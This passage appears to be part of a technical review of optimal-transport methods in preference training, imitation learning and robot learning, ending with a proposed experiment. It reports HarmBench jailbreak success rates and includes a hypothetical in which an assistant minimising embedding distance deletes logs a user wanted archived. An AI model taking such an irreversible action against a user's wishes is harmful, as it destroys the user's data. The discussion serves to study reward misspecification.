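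A second, paired version keeps the two answers to each prompt together. It calculates how strongly the model favours the preferred answer, and compares these margins by rank with those of the reference model. Over four training runs with a different judge, the unpaired version averaged 48.1%, the paired version 46.8%, IPO 45.7% and DPO 39.2%. The paired version's lead over IPO is smaller than the variation between runs. The unpaired version, which doesn't use information about which answers share a prompt, did at least as well as the paired one, so better matching of answers to prompts can't explain the gains.

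The unpaired version also works when each prompt has only one rated answer, a setting where DPO and IPO cannot be used. On one such dataset, about safety, it scored 56.3% on a truthfulness test, compared with 43.5% for KTO, but the two were within a point of each other on the other five tests. On another dataset, they were within a point on all six tests.

### Margins for similar answers

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, use transport to train a reward model. Standard Bradley–Terry training only asks the preferred answer to score higher, which may leave almost no gap between two similar answers. APLOT asks for a larger gap when the answers are hard to tell apart, by subtracting a margin μ<sub>*i*</sub> from the difference in rewards before computing the loss. To set the margins, it couples the preferred prompt–answer pairs in a batch with the rejected ones at the cost

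$$C_{ij} = \gamma S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\sigma(r_i^+ - r_j^-)\bigr).$$

Here *S<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of the two embeddings, *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *r<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the current rewards, and σ turns their difference into a probability. The margin μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the part of the total transport cost that comes from preferred answer *i*.

Matching similar answers has a higher transport cost here, the reverse of the usual convention. The minimum-cost plan therefore tends to match a preferred answer with rejected answers that don't resemble it. The most similar rejected answer, often the other answer to the same prompt, may then contribute little to the margin meant to separate it from the preferred answer.

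Even so, the reward models improved. A two-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on 40,000 comparisons matched 73.8% of held-out preferences from the same source. Standard training reached 68.8%, a fixed margin 69.6% and the best alternative 71.5%, although Li and colleagues took these baseline figures from an earlier paper. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, APLOT scored 81.3%, against 70.3% for standard training and 78.7% for the best alternative. APLOT did best when γ was about 0.5, so both parts of the cost were useful.

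A simpler version adds up the costs in each row without solving a transport problem. Both versions passed 90% validation accuracy within half a pass through the data. APLOT later passed 94%, while the baselines levelled off between 88% and 92%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the margins rather than the coupling. The comparison also changes the size of the margins. By the published formulas, the plan's entries average 1/*N*² in a batch of *N* examples, while the simpler version gives every cost a weight of 1. A better control would give every cost a weight of 1/*N*².

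### Moving probability between tokens

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, add a transport term to existing training methods. It moves the model's probabilities for the next token towards a target distribution, which they calculate from how often each token occurs in preferred and rejected answers. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be token *i*'s share of the preferred text minus its share of the rejected text. Some of these differences are negative, so Zhu and colleagues subtract the lowest one from all of them and rescale the results to add up to one. Since the differences add up to zero, the target for a vocabulary of *n* tokens is

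$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{d_i}{|\min_j d_j|}\right).$$

A token that is equally common in both kinds of answer, or appears in neither, gets a probability of exactly 1/*n*. The target is therefore nearly uniform over the vocabulary and the same for every prompt. A model that matched this target would write gibberish, so the term can be useful only as a small addition to the main training objective.

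The cost of moving probability from one token to another is the difference between the lengths of their embedding vectors. Zhu and colleagues argue that this cost captures relations of meaning, but it ignores the direction of the vectors. The cost is zero between two tokens whose embeddings have equal lengths, even if they point in opposite directions.

They tested the method on HarmBench, a collection of attacks that try to make models produce harmful text. Adding the term lowered the success rate of the attacks in all 72 comparisons, which covered three models, four training methods and six attacks. For Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, they also tried an earlier token-level method called DEFT and a version of PLOT in which moving probability between any two different tokens costs 1:

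| Training | Zero-shot attacks | Few-shot attacks | GCG attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 25.8% | 30.1% |
| DPO with DEFT | 5.7% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| DPO with PLOT, equal costs | 4.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| DPO with PLOT, embedding lengths | 4.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |

On five of the six attacks, equal costs gave at least 86% of the full reduction. With equal costs, the transport distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so computing it doesn't require a coupling. The embeddings help somewhat, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on which tokens are close to each other. The measure of difference still matters, since zero-shot attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compared with 4.3% for PLOT in the same test.

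### Following an expert's path

Imitation is a more natural use of transport, because two good performances of a task rarely run at the same speed. A robot may reach for a cup in two seconds when the expert took three. Transport can match moments in the robot's performance with moments in the expert's.

*Align Your Intents* (Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called AILOT, which matches each state in an agent's recorded path with states in an expert's path. The "intents" are embeddings of these states, not representations of what anybody wants. They are learned so that the squared distance between two embeddings grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps from one state to the other. The cost of matching two states is the squared distance between their embeddings plus the squared distance between the embeddings a few steps later, so the agent has to move like the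 expert as well as be in the same place. States with low matching costs receive high rewards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on those rewards.

Bobrin and colleagues tested AILOT, a transport method, on nine datasets of simulated robots that run, hop or walk, with one expert demonstration for each task and no record of the expert's actions. AILOT's total score was 732.8. OTR, an earlier transport method that measures distances between the raw states, scored 685.6. The same learning algorithm scored 692.4 with the true rewards, and CLUE, which measures distance to a learned summary of the expert's behaviour, scored 714.5. Transport therefore did slightly worse than the true rewards with OTR's distance and better with AILOT's, although the two methods also differ in other details.

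If the expert provides several demonstrations, an agent could earn its reward by matching any one of them, which would resemble an acceptance relation with several right answers. The paper's text describes this rule, taking the highest reward across demonstrations, but its pseudocode takes the lowest, which would favour staying close to all of them. Either way, the choice among demonstrations happens outside the transport problem. Bobrin and colleagues also acknowledge that performance may drop when the expert has several goals, the situation the many-to-many model is meant for.

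### Teaching a robot which differences matter

People sometimes care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. In Tian, Wu and colleagues' *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), one robot picks up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, but its user wants it to hold the edges. The paper's method, RAPL, matches the frames of the robot's video with those of a preferred video. The transport cost is a distance between embeddings of the frames, and a frame earns a high reward if its cost is low.

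RAPL learns the embedding from people's rankings of three videos at a time, adjusting it until the transport distances agree with the rankings. Tian and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings from a simulated user, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. Five other versions used the same kind of transport reward with different embeddings, such as one from a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and none succeeded more than about 10% of the time.

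A reward model that learned directly from the same 150 rankings also succeeded no more than about 10% of the time, so RAPL made better use of limited feedback. With 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time. In experiments with real robots, Tian and colleagues started from 20 human rankings, used the learned reward to generate many more, and reported needing a fifth of the usual human data. However, they didn't combine the learned embedding with a simpler way of comparing videos, so it is unclear how much the transport step contributes.

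### When transport made control worse

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEgo*, tried to teach robots from videos that people recorded while using their hands. They used about 2,659 hours of training data, including roughly 20 hours of people and robots performing the same tasks. On those 20 hours, one version of the model used transport to bring its internal representations of human and robot actions closer together. The transport cost for each human-robot pair was the squared distance between the two representations, weighted by how well the movements of the hand and gripper corresponded. The model also had separate output layers for humans and robots.

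The robot then attempted seven tasks, such as hanging up a cup, ten times each under familiar conditions and ten times with a change such as dimmer light or a rotated pot:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 30 of 70 | 16 of 70 | 46 of 140 |
| Human and robot data | 31 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 61 of 140 |
| Human and robot data, with transport | 27 of 70 | 22 of 70 | 49 of 140 |

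Transport removed most of the benefit of the human data and hurt performance most under changed conditions. The evidence is limited, because a difference of 12 successes in 140 independent trials would arise about one time in seven even if transport had no effect. The trials also probably weren't fully independent, since the robot tended either to succeed at a given task nearly every time or to fail at it nearly every time.

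Wu and colleagues don't establish why transport hurt performance. One possibility is that people and robots need different actions to produce the same movement, so bringing their representations together discards information the robot needs. The fixed totals could also be a cause. If a batch contains five human demonstrations of hanging a cup but only three robot ones, transport with equal weights has to match some of the human demonstrations with robot demonstrations of other tasks.

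The robot did better, succeeding in 75 of 140 trials, when a separate training stage expressed human and robot movements in the same coordinates. The model trained this way had slightly less similar representations of humans and robots doing the same task than the model with separate output layers and no transport, but it distinguished different tasks better. Wu and colleagues conclude that alignment has to preserve the differences that matter for action as well as bring representations closer.

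### Close in the embedding, different in effect

The same problem would affect a transport model of intentions that used embedding distances as its costs. Suppose a user wants their old logs archived, and the assistant can either delete the logs or compress everything from last year into one file. An embedding might place "deleted the old logs" at a distance of 0.05 from "archived the old logs", because the sentences share almost every word, and the description of the compressed file at 0.40. An assistant that minimised this distance would delete the logs, even if the user would accept only the compressed file.

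Tian and colleagues report a simulated task in which the user wanted the robot to keep objects out of a forbidden zone on the way to the goal. A reward based on the distance between the current image and a goal image was high when the robot made progress, even if it went through the zone. The embedding had learned to represent progress on the task rather than what the user cared about.

Even a carefully trained distance has difficulty representing severe mistakes if it obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary geometric distance does. Suppose a behaviour is acceptable when it lies within 0.1 of the intention. In the folder example, D (free disk space) is then within 0.1 of both deletion and archiving, and T (delete the temporary files) is within 0.1 of deletion. The distance from T to archiving therefore cannot exceed 0.3, however strongly people with intention T would object to archiving.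 More generally, if two groups share one acceptable behaviour, neither can be far from the other's acceptable behaviours. A table with a separate cost for each pair of intention and behaviour has no such limit.

RAPL uses preferences to learn the distance. This worked well, but the information about what is acceptable then comes from the rankings, and transport only spreads it over the frames of a video. For language models, APLOT requires a clearer separation between answers that look alike, which seems a sensible precaution when "deleted" and "archived" lie close together.

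### A test of the many-to-many model

A direct test would need records of what people accept, which none of these datasets contains. Researchers could recruit people with real folders to tidy and ask each of them to write an instruction in their own words. They would run every available behaviour on copies of the files, and each person would mark all the results they accept and the one they like best. Three models would then train on the same records, seeing only the instructions and the files when they choose a behaviour:

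- A single-target model treats each person's favourite as the only right answer.
- A set model counts every accepted behaviour as right and minimises −log Σ<sub>*y*∈*A*</sub> π(*y* | *z*), where *A* is the set that the person accepts and *z* is what the assistant can see.
- A transport model uses the set model's estimates of what each person would accept, but assigns behaviours to a whole batch of requests at once, under limits on how often it can use each behaviour.

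The first two models can differ even on a single instruction. Suppose that 40% of people want sorting, 30% want the temporary files deleted, and 30% want disk space and would accept either deletion or archiving, but prefer archiving. Sorting is the most common favourite, but it satisfies only 40% of people. The set model would choose deletion, which 60% accept, although it is the favourite of only 30%. The experiment should also include a stronger single-target baseline that draws a new target at random from each person's accepted results on every pass through the data. Deletion would then be the most common target, at 45%. Without this baseline, the set model might do better only because it is compared with a model trained on favourites, which summarise the records poorly.

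The main measure should be the share of new people who accept the behaviour they get, with a separate count of serious losses such as deleted work. Each person has already judged every behaviour, so researchers can score all the models on the same people. If two models gave different outcomes for a tenth of people, researchers would need about 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 73%. With a separate group for each model, they would need about 3,550 people per group.

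The test should run once without limits on any behaviour and once with two scarce options, such as review by a person and a slow but careful analysis. Without limits, the transport model should do no better than the set model, because each request is a separate problem. Imposing arbitrary totals should make the transport model worse. With scarce options, it should satisfy more people than a set model that serves requests in order of arrival. Researchers should also replace the transport model's estimates with embedding distances, and include pairs of results that sound alike but people judge differently. If the set model beats both single-target baselines but the transport model never beats the set model, even when options are scarce, then representing several right answers helps but matching them by transport does not.
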